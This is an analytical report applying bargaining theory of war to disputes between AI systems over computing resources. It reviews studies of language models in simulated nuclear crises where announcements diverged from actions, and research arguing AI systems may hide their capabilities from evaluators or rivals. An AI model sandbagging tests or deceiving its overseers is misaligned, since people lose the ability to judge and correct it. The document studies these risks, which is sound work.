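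Fast progress is therefore dangerous in this model only when it is uneven. It could become uneven if, for example, a developer's AI speeds up that developer's own research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing research probably explained most of the speed-up. The estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from rivals, who may have sped up as well. If one of two equal developers doubled twice while the other doubled once, the odds would again move from 0.50 to 0.67.

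A sudden jump in relative power would be worse. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney considers states racing to build superintelligence and thinks the first state to build it alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive advantage over all others. Its rivals would therefore have a strong reason to attack before it succeeded, even though they would accept a guaranteed share of the benefits. One reader replied that the chance of such an advantage is below 10%, because hidden nuclear forces are hard to disable and drone swarms may have countermeasures. Another expected the military uses to spread so gradually that other governments would see no moment of danger.

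These disagreements change the answer a great deal. Suppose two equals know that one of them will reach superintelligence next round. It will then either be certain to win any fight or be no better at fighting than before. If a decisive advantage is 50% likely, the expected Δ is 0.25, and the other attacks when fighting would destroy less than 20%. If it is 10% likely, the expected Δ is 0.05 and the threshold falls to about 5%. The declining party acts on the shift it expects, so a false belief in a coming jump could start a fight as easily as a true one.

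### Losing power by waiting

Two systems can face the same problem when neither is growing. Suppose that striking first raises a system's chance of winning by *f* and being struck first lowers it by *f*. A wins with probability *p* + *f* if it attacks and *p* − *f* if B does. By bargaining instead of attacking, A gives B a chance to strike first, and the odds move by 2*f*. Powell shows that patient parties then have no division that both prefer to striking first when

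2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

With even odds and *d* = 0.1, an *f* of only 0.06 is enough. If *f* = 0.1, each system could expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from attacking first, and no division can give both more than that. Both would still do better by agreeing not to attack, but neither can be sure the other will hold back.

This form might be more worrying for AI systems, since they may be able to act on an advantage very quickly. An attack that cuts a data centre's power before its defenders can respond could make *f* large. Backups and independent power supplies would make it smaller. An assessor who looked only at growth rates would miss this risk.

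Powell also describes a shift of power inside one of the parties. Take the company that owns A, where one team currently controls the system. Whoever is in control gets 80% of the company's gains and everyone else gets 20%. The team has an even chance of staying in control if the company settles, but a 90% chance if A fights and wins. With even odds and *d* = 0.1, the sums for the team are:

- A settlement that gives A a share *x* is worth 0.5*x* to the team.
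- Fighting is worth 0.45 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.33.

The team therefore insists on a settlement of at least 0.67. B will concede no more than 0.55, and the company as a whole would have accepted 0.45. The team and B fight because the rest of the company can't promise to look after the team once the team has lost control.

Finally, the burden of guarding against attack can lead to war even when relative power is steady, so Powell treats it as a separate mechanism. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into either war or some form of dictatorship. He wrote that the country might have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. If A and B had to use 15% of the chips for ever to guard against each other, while a fight would destroy 10% and leave the winner with nobody to guard against,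 fighting would leave more chips for other uses than peace would. An assessor should therefore ask how much the parties devote to defence even when their relative power is steady.

### Concessions that add to power

Chips are awkward to bargain over because they are valuable in themselves and also help a side fight for more of them. If B hands over 5,000 chips to keep the peace, A will be better placed to demand another 5,000. States have faced the same problem with strategic territory. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war.

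In a model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, concessions that shift the odds of winning a fight never lead to war as long as small concessions change those odds only slightly. A makes a series of demands, each of which B is just willing to accept, and B may lose a great deal without ever having a good moment to fight. Peace breaks down when a single concession makes the odds jump. If fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the value, Powell finds that a fight is certain only if the odds jump by at least *d*/(1 − *d*), the same threshold as before.

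Powell thinks jumps that large are rather implausible for territory, but they may be easier to produce with computing capacity. A few thousand more chips might make little difference until A has enough to train a much stronger model, and a single site might control the power supply to several others. With *d* = 0.1, B could safely give up a thousand chips scattered across many sites but have reason to fight over a switching station. The assessor needs to consider what each concession would let the other side do, as well as how many chips it contains.

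The parties could also bargain over power directly. Chadefaux shows that shifts in power never lead to war if both sides have full information and can negotiate over the sources of their power. A rising state can give up an arms programme or accept a demilitarised zone, so that its rival has less to fear. If war comes anyway, negotiating over power must have been impossible or not worthwhile. Outside parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility (how easily a resource can move from one use to another) can all make it less worthwhile.

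The fungibility of chips seems a serious problem, because a promise to use a new delivery only for customers means little if A could use the same chips for an attack the next day. An agreement that A and B take deliveries of equal size on the same date would be easier to check. It would let both grow without changing their relative power, though it wouldn't prevent a shift if one of them found a better algorithm.

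Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models people who can halt AI development before it makes AI more capable and less dependent on them. They halt it whenever the next bargain would be worse for them than the present one. This can leave both sides poorer than if the AI had made a binding promise. Mohseni argues that such a promise is more likely to work if it is made while people still have leverage, because the AI may later be able to get around whatever enforces it. Two equally powerful AI systems are better placed to make such a deal than people facing a far more capable AI, because each can still hurt the other. They would lose that advantage if they waited until one had pulled ahead.

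### What happens when people play the game

The theory is hard to test against history because nobody can observe how much a leader cares about the future. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment on 72 students. In each anonymous pair, one player proposed how to divide a resource and the other accepted or refused. After a refusal, a lottery decided who got the whole resource in that round and later ones, and each player gave up a fifth of one round's resource. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning a lottery held in the first round and a 70% chance in any later round.

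Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. For half the students it was 70%, and the theory predicted that they would refuse every offer in the first round. For the other half it was 30%, and the theory predicted that they would accept an offer of 73% of the resource.

The results went in the predicted direction once the students had some practice. The figures below are for refusals in the first round of play.

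| Offers included | 70% chance of continuing | 30% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first run | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second run | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, first run | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, second run | 61% | 35% |

The gap for all offers in the second run could be chance (*p* = 0.08), but the gap for generous offers is much clearer (*p* < 0.01). This is good evidence that people become more willing to fight over a coming decline when they expect to live with it longer. Tingley reports that McBride and Skaperdas independently reached a similar result with a different model. In many other games, by contrast, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a longer future can make cooperation easier.

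The evidence for an exact threshold is much weaker. Students in the group with the longer future accepted many offers they should have refused. In the other group, proposers offered too little, averaging 0.63 in the second run instead of 0.73. Responders in that group refused over a third of even the generous offers. The power shift was also the same size for everyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether fighting becomes more common once Δ passes a particular value. Tingley suggested varying the size of the shift in later work.

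Evidence from real wars gives some support to the theory that expected shifts in power can lead to war. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each state is to win a future war. It finds that when a state's expected chance of winning rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. However, these expectations come from the model, not from the leaders themselves.

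Britain before the Second World War shows why better information may not prevent war. Powell argues that Britain was unsure in the 1930s how much would satisfy Hitler, and that as it learned more, it became surer that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than accommodate. An auditor who told two AI systems the truth about their relative strength could settle a disagreement over their odds of winning. But if one system would soon be much stronger, the same information might hasten a preventive attack by the other. Delaney raises the same worry about making AI progress more transparent to rival states.

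No one yet seems to have published comparable tests in which AI agents face shifts of different sizes. Tingley's game would be easy to adapt. Researchers could fix the cost of fighting at a tenth of the total value, vary Δ from 0.02 to 0.4, and see whether refusals rise sharply around 0.11 when the agents expect the game to last. They should also disguise the game, because a model that had read Fearon and Powell might give the textbook answer in the test but behave differently when managing real hardware.

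### Estimating the shift

An assessor needs an estimate of Δ for each pair of systems that might fight. One way to make it would be to:

1. Find out how far ahead each system and its owner look, and how often they can revise an agreement.
2. Estimate today's odds by running simulated attacks between copies of the systems, using the hardware and access that each really has.
3. List the changes due within that period, such as chip deliveries, new models and expiring hosting contracts.
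4. Run the simulations again with those changes, and again with each side striking first.
5. Ask each party what shift it expects, because it will act on its own estimate.
6. Compare the shift, in each round and over the whole period, with *d*/(1 − *d*) for both a low and a high estimate of *d*.

Suppose A and B each run on 50,000 chips of their own, besides the 100,000 in dispute, and A is due to receive 50,000 more next month. If the odds follow each side's share of chips, A's chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.67. But the simulated attacks might show that the extra chips help A very little because B's defences don't depend on the number of chips. If A's chance rises only to 0.55, a preventive attack makes sense for B only if fighting would destroy less than about 5%, instead of 14%. This difference is large enough to justify running the simulations.

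### How benchmarks mislead

Published benchmark scores are much easier to use, but they can give a badly wrong Δ. METR's time horizon, for example, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It leaves out how many copies of the model can run, what it can access, and how well its owner protects the buildings that house it. A system with half its rival's time horizon could still be stronger if it had a hundred times as many chips.

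The tasks also cover only part of what a fight would require. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the speed-up it measured may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Success at breaking into a computer is fairly easy to check, so that part of fighting power may well follow the trend, but the ability to judge whether a rival is bluffing or whether a data centre can survive a siege may not.

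An assessor who could measure capability perfectly would still have to guess how it affects the odds of winning. The table shows what happens when one of two equally capable systems doubles its capability, under three assumptions about those odds.

| Odds of winning depend on | Chance after doubling | Rival attacks if fighting destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of capability | 0.59 | 8% |
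| Capability | 0.67 | 14% |
| Square of capability | 0.80 | 23% |

Nobody knows which row best describes AI systems, and the best row may differ between hacking and physical attacks, so reporting a range is more honest than picking the middle row.

Measurement error is less of a problem for trends than for comparisons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human working time were systematically wrong. An error that affected both systems equally would cancel out in a comparison. If it affected only one, two equally powerful systems would appear to have odds of 0.70 to 0.30, and the assessor could mistake a change of test for a large shift in power.

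Outsiders may not see the relevant evidence. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable way to avoid helping competitors, but it leaves them to guess how fast Anthropic is moving, and they may guess too high.

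The systems might also distort the scores. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI does better to hide its ability, provided that hiding takes little effort and is hard to detect. Well-meaning systems have this incentive as well as hostile ones, so observers could not infer a system's ability or intentions from a low score. The same reasoning should apply between rivals. If A knows that B will attack once A's score passes a certain level, A has a strong reason to keep its score just below that level, and B will be unable to tell whether a flat score means no growth or a great deal.

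## Checking what each system can hide

If A keeps its test scores low, B can't tell whether A is weak or strong. That uncertainty isn't enough to start a fight, because A could tell B the truth. In Fearon's explanation of war by private information, A must therefore also have a reason to misrepresent its strength.

### How a good estimate can still lead to war

Suppose a fight over the 100,000 chips would destroy a fifth of them. B thinks A's chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.7, and A knows which is right. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

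Fighting is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to a weak A and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to a strong one. B has two offers worth considering:

- If B offers 0.56, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 0.44.
- If B offers 0.32, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.68. A strong A fights, which leaves B with an expected 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Compared with the safe offer, the low offer gains B 0.24 if A is weak and loses it 0.20 if A is strong. B therefore makes the low offer when it thinks the probability that A is weak is above 0.20/0.44, or about 0.45. At a probability of 0.6, the low offer gives B 0.50 on average, so B makes it despite a 40% risk of war. B's estimate may be accurate, and better reasoning wouldn't change its choice.

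Talking doesn't help, because a weak A gets 0.56 instead of 0.32 if B believes it is strong. A weak A would therefore claim to be strong whenever a strong A would, so B learns nothing from the claim. If a weak A had nothing to gain by lying, A could remove the danger with one honest message about its strength.

In this version of the game, a strong A has little reason to prove its strength. It gets 0.56 whether it accepts the safe offer or fights, and B bears all the losses from a war. B, the party that lacks the information, may therefore be willing to give up the most for an inspection.

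The danger depends on how much fighting would destroy. If the two possible chances of winning differ by *h*, B gambles once the probability that A is weak exceeds

*d*/(*d* + *h*(1 − *d*)).

With *h* = 0.3, this threshold is 0.77 if fighting destroys half the chips, but only 0.06 if it destroys 2%. When B expects a fight to destroy few chips, even a small chance that A is weak can be enough for B to risk fighting.

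An AI system could hide facts about its strength, such as how many copies it can run, which flaws it has found in a rival's software, and where it keeps its backups. It could also hide how willing it is to fight and what its owner has instructed it to do. Some of these secrets make a system look weaker than it is. A might keep an attack method secret so that it still works later, even though B is more likely to make a low offer if it doesn't know about the method. Fighting would eventually reveal much of A's strength, but a party can keep hiding which terms it would accept while the war continues.

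### When silence gives a party away

Proof of A's strength affects bargaining differently from unverified claims about it. Suppose B can test a copy of A, and A can refuse the test but can't fake the result. Suppose also that once B knows A's strength, the two evenly split what they save by not fighting, so a strong A gets 0.66 and a weak A gets 0.42.

A strong A now has a reason to agree to the test. B will take a refusal as a sign of weakness and offer a weak A's share, so a weak A gains nothing by refusing. The same reasoning applies with more levels of strength. If A's chance of winning could be 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, an A with a 0.7 chance will take the test. B will then assume that an A that refuses has at most a 0.6 chance, so an A with a 0.6 chance will want to take the test too, and so on down to the weakest.

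Economists call this unravelling. If it always happened, two AI systems that could inspect each other would have few secrets left that could lead them to fight. But it can fail if the test takes a lot of resources, or if B suspects that A cannot take it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) show in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that it can also fail when the test takes no resources and everyone knows it is available.

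In one example, two countries are on the verge of war over territory. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is strong or weak. The second also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors measuring its army would discover which. The first country would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it wouldn't attack blindly. But letting the inspectors in would expose the second country to a sneak attack. If the first country is confident enough that the army is weak when it is actually strong, the second country refuses inspection and the two go to war.

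Suppose A's last backup is at one of two sites, and a test of A's strength would reveal which one. Suppose also that B would then destroy the backup, and A would lose 0.15 as a result. A strong A that took the test would end up with 0.66 − 0.15 = 0.51. It can get 0.56 by fighting, so it refuses the test. In this case, any loss above 0.10 would prevent disclosure. Demonstrating an attack method creates a similar problem, because B could then repair the flaw.

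### Revealing a secret only to a party that has bound itself

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each party hands its decisions to a program that can examine the other's program before revealing anything. A's program would reveal A's strength only if B's program was bound to accept the agreed split and leave the backup alone. Otherwise it would reveal nothing and carry out a punishment, such as fighting.

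The paper proves that with such programs, a very wide range of outcomes can be an equilibrium, including outcomes that waste nothing. The outcome only has to be achievable and to give each party at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. In the proof, if everyone uses the agreed programs, they all disclose their secrets and carry out the deal. If one party uses a different program, the others share their secrets with each other but not with that party, and punish it as hard as they can, so nobody gains by switching. A weak A can't profit by claiming to be strong either, because the deal depends on strength that B has verified.

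Programs that cooperate only with an exact list of other programs would be fragile, since rival developers are unlikely to write matching code. DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed programs that simulate one another and cooperate if the others do. To stop the simulations from going on forever, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A shared random signal makes them do so at the same time. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

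The result depends on strong assumptions:

- A party can withhold private information but can't fake it.
- Each party can bind itself in a way that depends on what the others have bound themselves to do.
- The parties start with the same beliefs about how strong each might be, and they trust a common source of random numbers.
- They have settled on the same deal. If A's program insists on 0.66 and B's allows only 0.60, proof of A's strength won't produce an agreement.

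DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that this requires more transparency and ability to commit than present AI systems or human institutions have. They also leave open how A could prove that the code it disclosed controls its behaviour. A might show B a peaceful program and run a different one. Even with a genuine copy, B wouldn't know how many other copies A keeps offline, and the copy might behave differently if it detected that B was testing it.

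Sharing code might also give away the secrets the program is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both systems in a secure box, where they can read each other's code in full but report only what their programs agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. This could prevent leaks, but B would still need evidence that the other system's copy matches the system outside the box.

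*NDAI Agreements* (2025) analyses a similar arrangement for selling inventions. An inventor may have to show a buyer an idea to sell it, but the buyer could take the idea without paying. In the model, AI agents for the two sides bargain inside secure hardware. If the agents faithfully serve their owners and the secret is worth no more than a certain security limit, the inventor discloses everything and both sides gain. Above that limit, the inventor holds something back. A secret that could decide who gets 100,000 chips might well be worth too much for the hardware to protect.

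### Announcements and actions in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI models handle secrets and promises in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1000, but the models saw only the descriptions. Payne counted an action as matching the announcement if their numbers were within 50 of each other.

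| Model | Matched the announcement | Went further | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude did what it announced 84% of the time when escalation was low, but it went further than announced in 70% of mid-level moves and 60% of high-level ones. A system's honesty when little is at stake is therefore poor evidence that it will be honest in a crisis. Claude's rivals could see this pattern in their records of its recent moves, but they didn't adapt.

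Payne treats these gaps as deception, but some of them may have other causes. By one of Payne's accounts of the rules, a rival saw an announcement only after both sides had moved, so it could build a reputation but couldn't mislead the rival about that turn's move. The game also sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme by accident. In one case GPT-5.2 announced and chose an action worth 725, an accident raised it to 1000, and Payne lists the gap as 275. If the totals also count accidents as gaps, the 46 turns with accidents could explain a good part of the roughly 105 moves that went further than announced.

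Only the side that escalated by accident knew it was an accident. Payne prompted the models to consider explaining, but none ever told its rival that an escalation was unintended. An explanation might not have helped much, since a model that had escalated on purpose could have said the same thing.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. It lost all four games without a deadline against the other models, but won six of eight with one. It reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

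GPT-5.2's rivals had seen how it behaved when there was always another turn, but nobody in the game knew how it would behave on the last turn, so it was not necessarily hiding anything. An AI system's willingness to fight can be more private than a general's, because even its developer may not know it.

The deadline results are suggestive, but the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, whichever side held more territory on turn 15 won everything. In another, the models were told that the enemy might be about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story around it.

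### How much the rules encouraged nuclear use

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also uses 95%, but for games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. The figure for tactical use is less certain than it looks, because it covers every action numbered 450 or higher, including two, at 850 and 950, that are threats to attack cities and not strikes.

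Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into it twice.

The scoring rewarded escalation. The side that took the higher-numbered action gained territory, with the amount depending on the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Making a concession therefore meant losing territory, so it is less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions. Strategic threats also counted for much less until one side had reached the level of tactical use, which gave models a reason to escalate to that level.

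Most importantly for the bargaining theory, one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss. Fighting damaged both sides' forces but didn't shrink the territory they were competing for, so under the scoring, no peaceful split was better for both sides than fighting. The games are evidence about how the models bluff and misread one another, but not about whether they would fight if a good deal were available.

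The prompts pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, the models read that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that defeat would destroy their country and "all options must be considered". Payne points out that the three models behaved very differently under the same prompts. That is good evidence that the models differ, but the prompts could still have made all of them more aggressive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is better suited to testing this because it varies the sentences about existential threats and nuclear options across otherwise comparable scenarios.

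Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models also learn escalation from what people have written. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie object that games between AI models are evidence about the models, not about human leaders. This matters less when judging conflict between AI systems. The small number of games is a bigger problem, and so is the age of the models, since their successors may behave differently.

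### When more information makes things worse

A test that is only partly reliable can cause a war that would not have happened without it. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.7. If B instead puts the probability that A is weak at only 0.3, B makes the safe offer of 0.56 and there is no war. An auditor then gives B a test that always identifies a weak A correctly but sometimes classifies a strong A as weak.

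| How often the test mistakes a strong A for a weak one | Chance that A is weak after a "weak" result | Overall risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 81% | 7% |
| 30% | 59% | 21% |
| 50% | 46% | 35% |
| 60% | 42% | 0% |

A test is dangerous when it is good enough for B to act on but wrong often enough that some offers lead to fights. If the test is perfect, B always makes the right offer, and if it is very bad, B ignores the result and makes the safe offer. B may want a dangerous test anyway, because on average it gains from making lower offers. Early methods for inspecting AI systems could easily be tests of this kind.

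Even perfectly reliable disclosure can do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker can make a major attack, a minor attack or none. The table shows what each side gets.

| Attacker's choice | Against a strong defender | Against a weak defender |
|---|---|---|
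| Major attack | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| Stay away | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

If the attacker knows nothing, a minor attack gives it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for a major attack and 1 for none. It therefore makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. If an AI adviser knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly, it does so when the defender is strong, and the attacker stays away. When the adviser is silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and makes a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5.

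The adviser wants only to help the defender, but its silence does harm unless it commits in advance never to speak. Unravelling removes the uncertainty that protected the weak defender. Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to prove that this can happen, so the example doesn't show how often it would. But it suggests that before recommending disclosure, an assessor should ask what a rival would do to a system it knew to be weak.

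Private information can also leave the defender worse off if the attacker expects the defender to have it. In another of the paper's examples, the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2 when an adviser starts privately telling it the truth. The attacker expects the defender to be better informed and switches to a move that hurts the defender more.

Their main theorem concerns public advice in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In almost all such games, knowing the defender's best strategy makes it much easier to calculate the attacker's. If an adviser can't tell the attacker from the defender, and the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender, any public advice that always gives the defender its best strategy also gives the attacker what it needs. Two AI systems that would both lose by fighting aren't in a zero-sum game, but the same problem arises with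 advice about defending a particular data centre. It may be safer to publish only part of an audit. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which revealing some facts raises the defender's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, while revealing all of them leaves it at 0.5.

Better ways of proving commitments would make both promises and threats more credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that the resulting threats could badly damage almost any system's goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks* likewise treats commitment as an ability that can support both cooperation and extortion. For example, A might threaten to wreck one of B's sites unless B hands over 5,000 chips. B may ignore the threat if A can't prove that it would carry it out, but once A can prove this, the threat becomes worth making.

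The order in which systems gain abilities also matters here. A might learn to prove that it will attack under certain conditions before it can prove that it won't misuse what it learns in an inspection. B could protect itself from A's threats by committing never to give in to them, but the two would then fight if A had already committed to carrying out a threat.

Payne's games give only weak evidence about this danger. The models made 285 conditional threats, and the other side de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. Claude backed up its threats more consistently than GPT-5.2, but its threats succeeded only slightly more often, 29% of the time compared with 27%. The rules punished backing down, so credible threats might work better elsewhere. Payne also suggests that credibility can speed up a conflict, because two copies of Claude that believed each other's threats finished their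 game in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### What to ask for as evidence of mutual transparency

A developer's statement that its system is open to inspection isn't enough. An assessor should ask for:

- **Proof that the tested system is the one in use.** Inspectors could choose machines at random and compare the weights running on them with the weights they tested. They also need a count of the other copies, although this won't include copies on hardware that nobody has declared.
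- **Error rates for the inspection.** The developers could train some copies to look weaker or more peaceful than they are, and see how many the inspectors catch. The rate at which inspectors mistake strong systems for weak ones matters most in the example above.
- **Limits on what an inspection reveals.** A rival may need to know A's chance of winning, but not the location of its backups. The assessor should check what the inspectors can report, and whether the rival has bound itself not to exploit it before the inspection begins.
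- **Access for both sides.** If only A can inspect B, A may learn where to attack while B learns nothing. The assessor should also find out whether either side can already make credible threats.
- **Behaviour under pressure.** The assessor should compare what each system announces with what it does, at both low and high stakes. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would avoid the main weakness in Payne's comparison.

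The assessor could also measure how much private information affects bargaining between the actual systems. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has AI buyers and sellers negotiate when both know the other's limit, when only one does, and when neither does. When only one side knows, it also knows that the other doesn't. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a condition in which one agent gets full information without the other knowing. The assessor could run similar tests with A and B in a simulated dispute over the 100,000 chips. If they reach many more agreements when both know each other's limits, private information is probably a serious obstacle. If full information makes little difference, the assessor should look harder at the other causes of conflict.

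Some parties will refuse to provide this evidence, and their refusal may be hard to interpret. The government ministry might refuse inspection however strong or weak its system is, so its refusal would not be evidence of the system's strength. The system whose start-up closed could agree to inspection without asking an owner, but it has no developer to confirm which copies exist. In either case, the assessor should work with a range of possible strengths and check whether a rival would still make the safe offer across that range.

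## Checking whether the stakes can be divided

Two systems that know each other's limits can still fail to agree if neither will accept only part of what it wants. So far A and B could split the 100,000 chips in any proportion. Suppose instead that the chips are useful only to whoever controls all of them. With *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2, fighting has an expected value of 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B, so whichever system was left with nothing would rather fight. It therefore looks as if they must fight. Fearon accepted this argument in principle, but he doubted that it explains many wars.

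### A lottery in place of a fight

Powell replies that a fight is already a wasteful lottery. If A and B drew lots with the same odds instead, A would expect 0.60 and B 0.40, compared with 0.48 and 0.32 from fighting. Both would prefer drawing lots, even though the prize can't be divided.

The argument applies to complicated disputes as well as single battles. Two sides with the same information can agree on the probability that each would win, and they could avoid the destruction of fighting by settling the dispute in a way that gives each side that same probability. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, where both sides save money by going to arbitration instead of court if their chances are about the same in either.

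Arbitration helps only if it binds the loser. Whoever loses the draw gets nothing but can still fight, which is worth 0.48 of the disputed value to A and 0.32 to B. Each side could leave a deposit with an outsider and forfeit it by attacking, but the deposit would have to be worth more than that side's value from fighting. Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem because the loser remains free to fight.

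Even the draw can fail in this way. Two computers can toss a fair coin without a referee. Each sends the other an encrypted number, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum decides the winner. But the computer that reveals last learns the result first, and can refuse to continue if it has lost. Clifton counts indivisibility as a cause of conflict only where the parties can't randomise.

Compensating the loser is simpler, if the winner has something to offer. A could take all the chips and give B something else that B values at 0.35. B would then do better than by fighting and have no reason to attack later. Any compensation worth between 0.32 and 0.52 would suit both. So it makes sense to look for other things the parties value before asking whether they would honour a draw.

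### Why people refuse to divide land

People rarely settle wars by drawing lots, and several political scientists think that some stakes really are hard to divide. Toft (2001) argues in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* that negotiations fail when an ethnic minority demands sovereignty over the land it occupies and the state views that land as indivisible. War is less likely if only one of these conditions holds, and very unlikely if neither does. Toft tested the theory statistically and by comparing Moscow's dealings with Tatarstan, which signed a power-sharing treaty in 1994, and Chechnya, which Russian troops invaded that year.

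Whether a group fights also seems to depend on where it lives. According to *The Geography of Ethnic Violence* (Toft, 2010), concentrated groups defending a homeland often fight to the death, while dispersed or urban groups almost never turn to violence. *Ethnic diversity and conflict* summarises Toft's explanation that concentrated minorities are much more likely to regard their territory as indivisible. However, concentrated groups can also organise and hold ground more easily, so the same pattern could appear even if ideas about indivisibility made no difference.

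Holy places are probably the best candidates for a stake that nobody can share. *War on Sacred Grounds* (Hassner, 2025) examines the failed negotiations over the Temple Mount, or Haram el-Sharif, which led to clashes in 2000, and the rival claims at Ayodhya, which led to the destruction of a mosque in 1992. Hassner argues that such places are indivisible because of how believers experience the sacred. In summaries of this work titled *holy places*, Hassner allows exceptions only at minor folk sites and concludes that "coexistence is only possible where it matters the least."

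Hassner also describes successful compromises in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. He takes the Mecca case, a hostage crisis at Islam's holiest site, to suggest that governments should work with religious authorities who can interpret the rules on using force there, so the rules may be more flexible than they look. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* also takes a more optimistic view, based on evolutionary and cognitive research on religion.

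*Uncommon Ground* (Goddard, 2006) attributes indivisibility to how the parties justify their claims. Negotiators use whatever justifications win them support, but can then be trapped by them. Some justifications let each side recognise the other's claim as legitimate, while others make that impossible, so the territory appears indivisible. Goddard argues that indivisibility in Ulster came out of a struggle for support over Irish self-rule and was not inevitable. In a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), Goddard describes disputes that even shared sovereignty and compensation fail to resolve, so side payments may not work.

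Most of this evidence comes from case studies of disputes that were hard to settle. Scholars may have called the stakes in these disputes indivisible because the parties refused to share them, so it is difficult to tell whether seeing a stake as indivisible caused the refusal. Toft's comparison is more informative because one of its two disputes ended peacefully.

But Powell's reply is also incomplete because it assumes that the parties care only about who gets the prize. Believers might find drawing lots for a holy site offensive whatever the result. In the example, B gains only 0.08 by drawing lots instead of fighting, so B would rather fight if its aversion to drawing lots outweighed that gain.

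AI agents might not care about stakes of this kind. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) tested this in a virtual town of 25 language-model agents, split into two arbitrary groups. For three simulated days, the researchers repeatedly told each agent whether it felt a "realistic" threat from the other group, to safety and resources, and whether it felt a "symbolic" one, to values and traditions. The experiment covered all four combinations.

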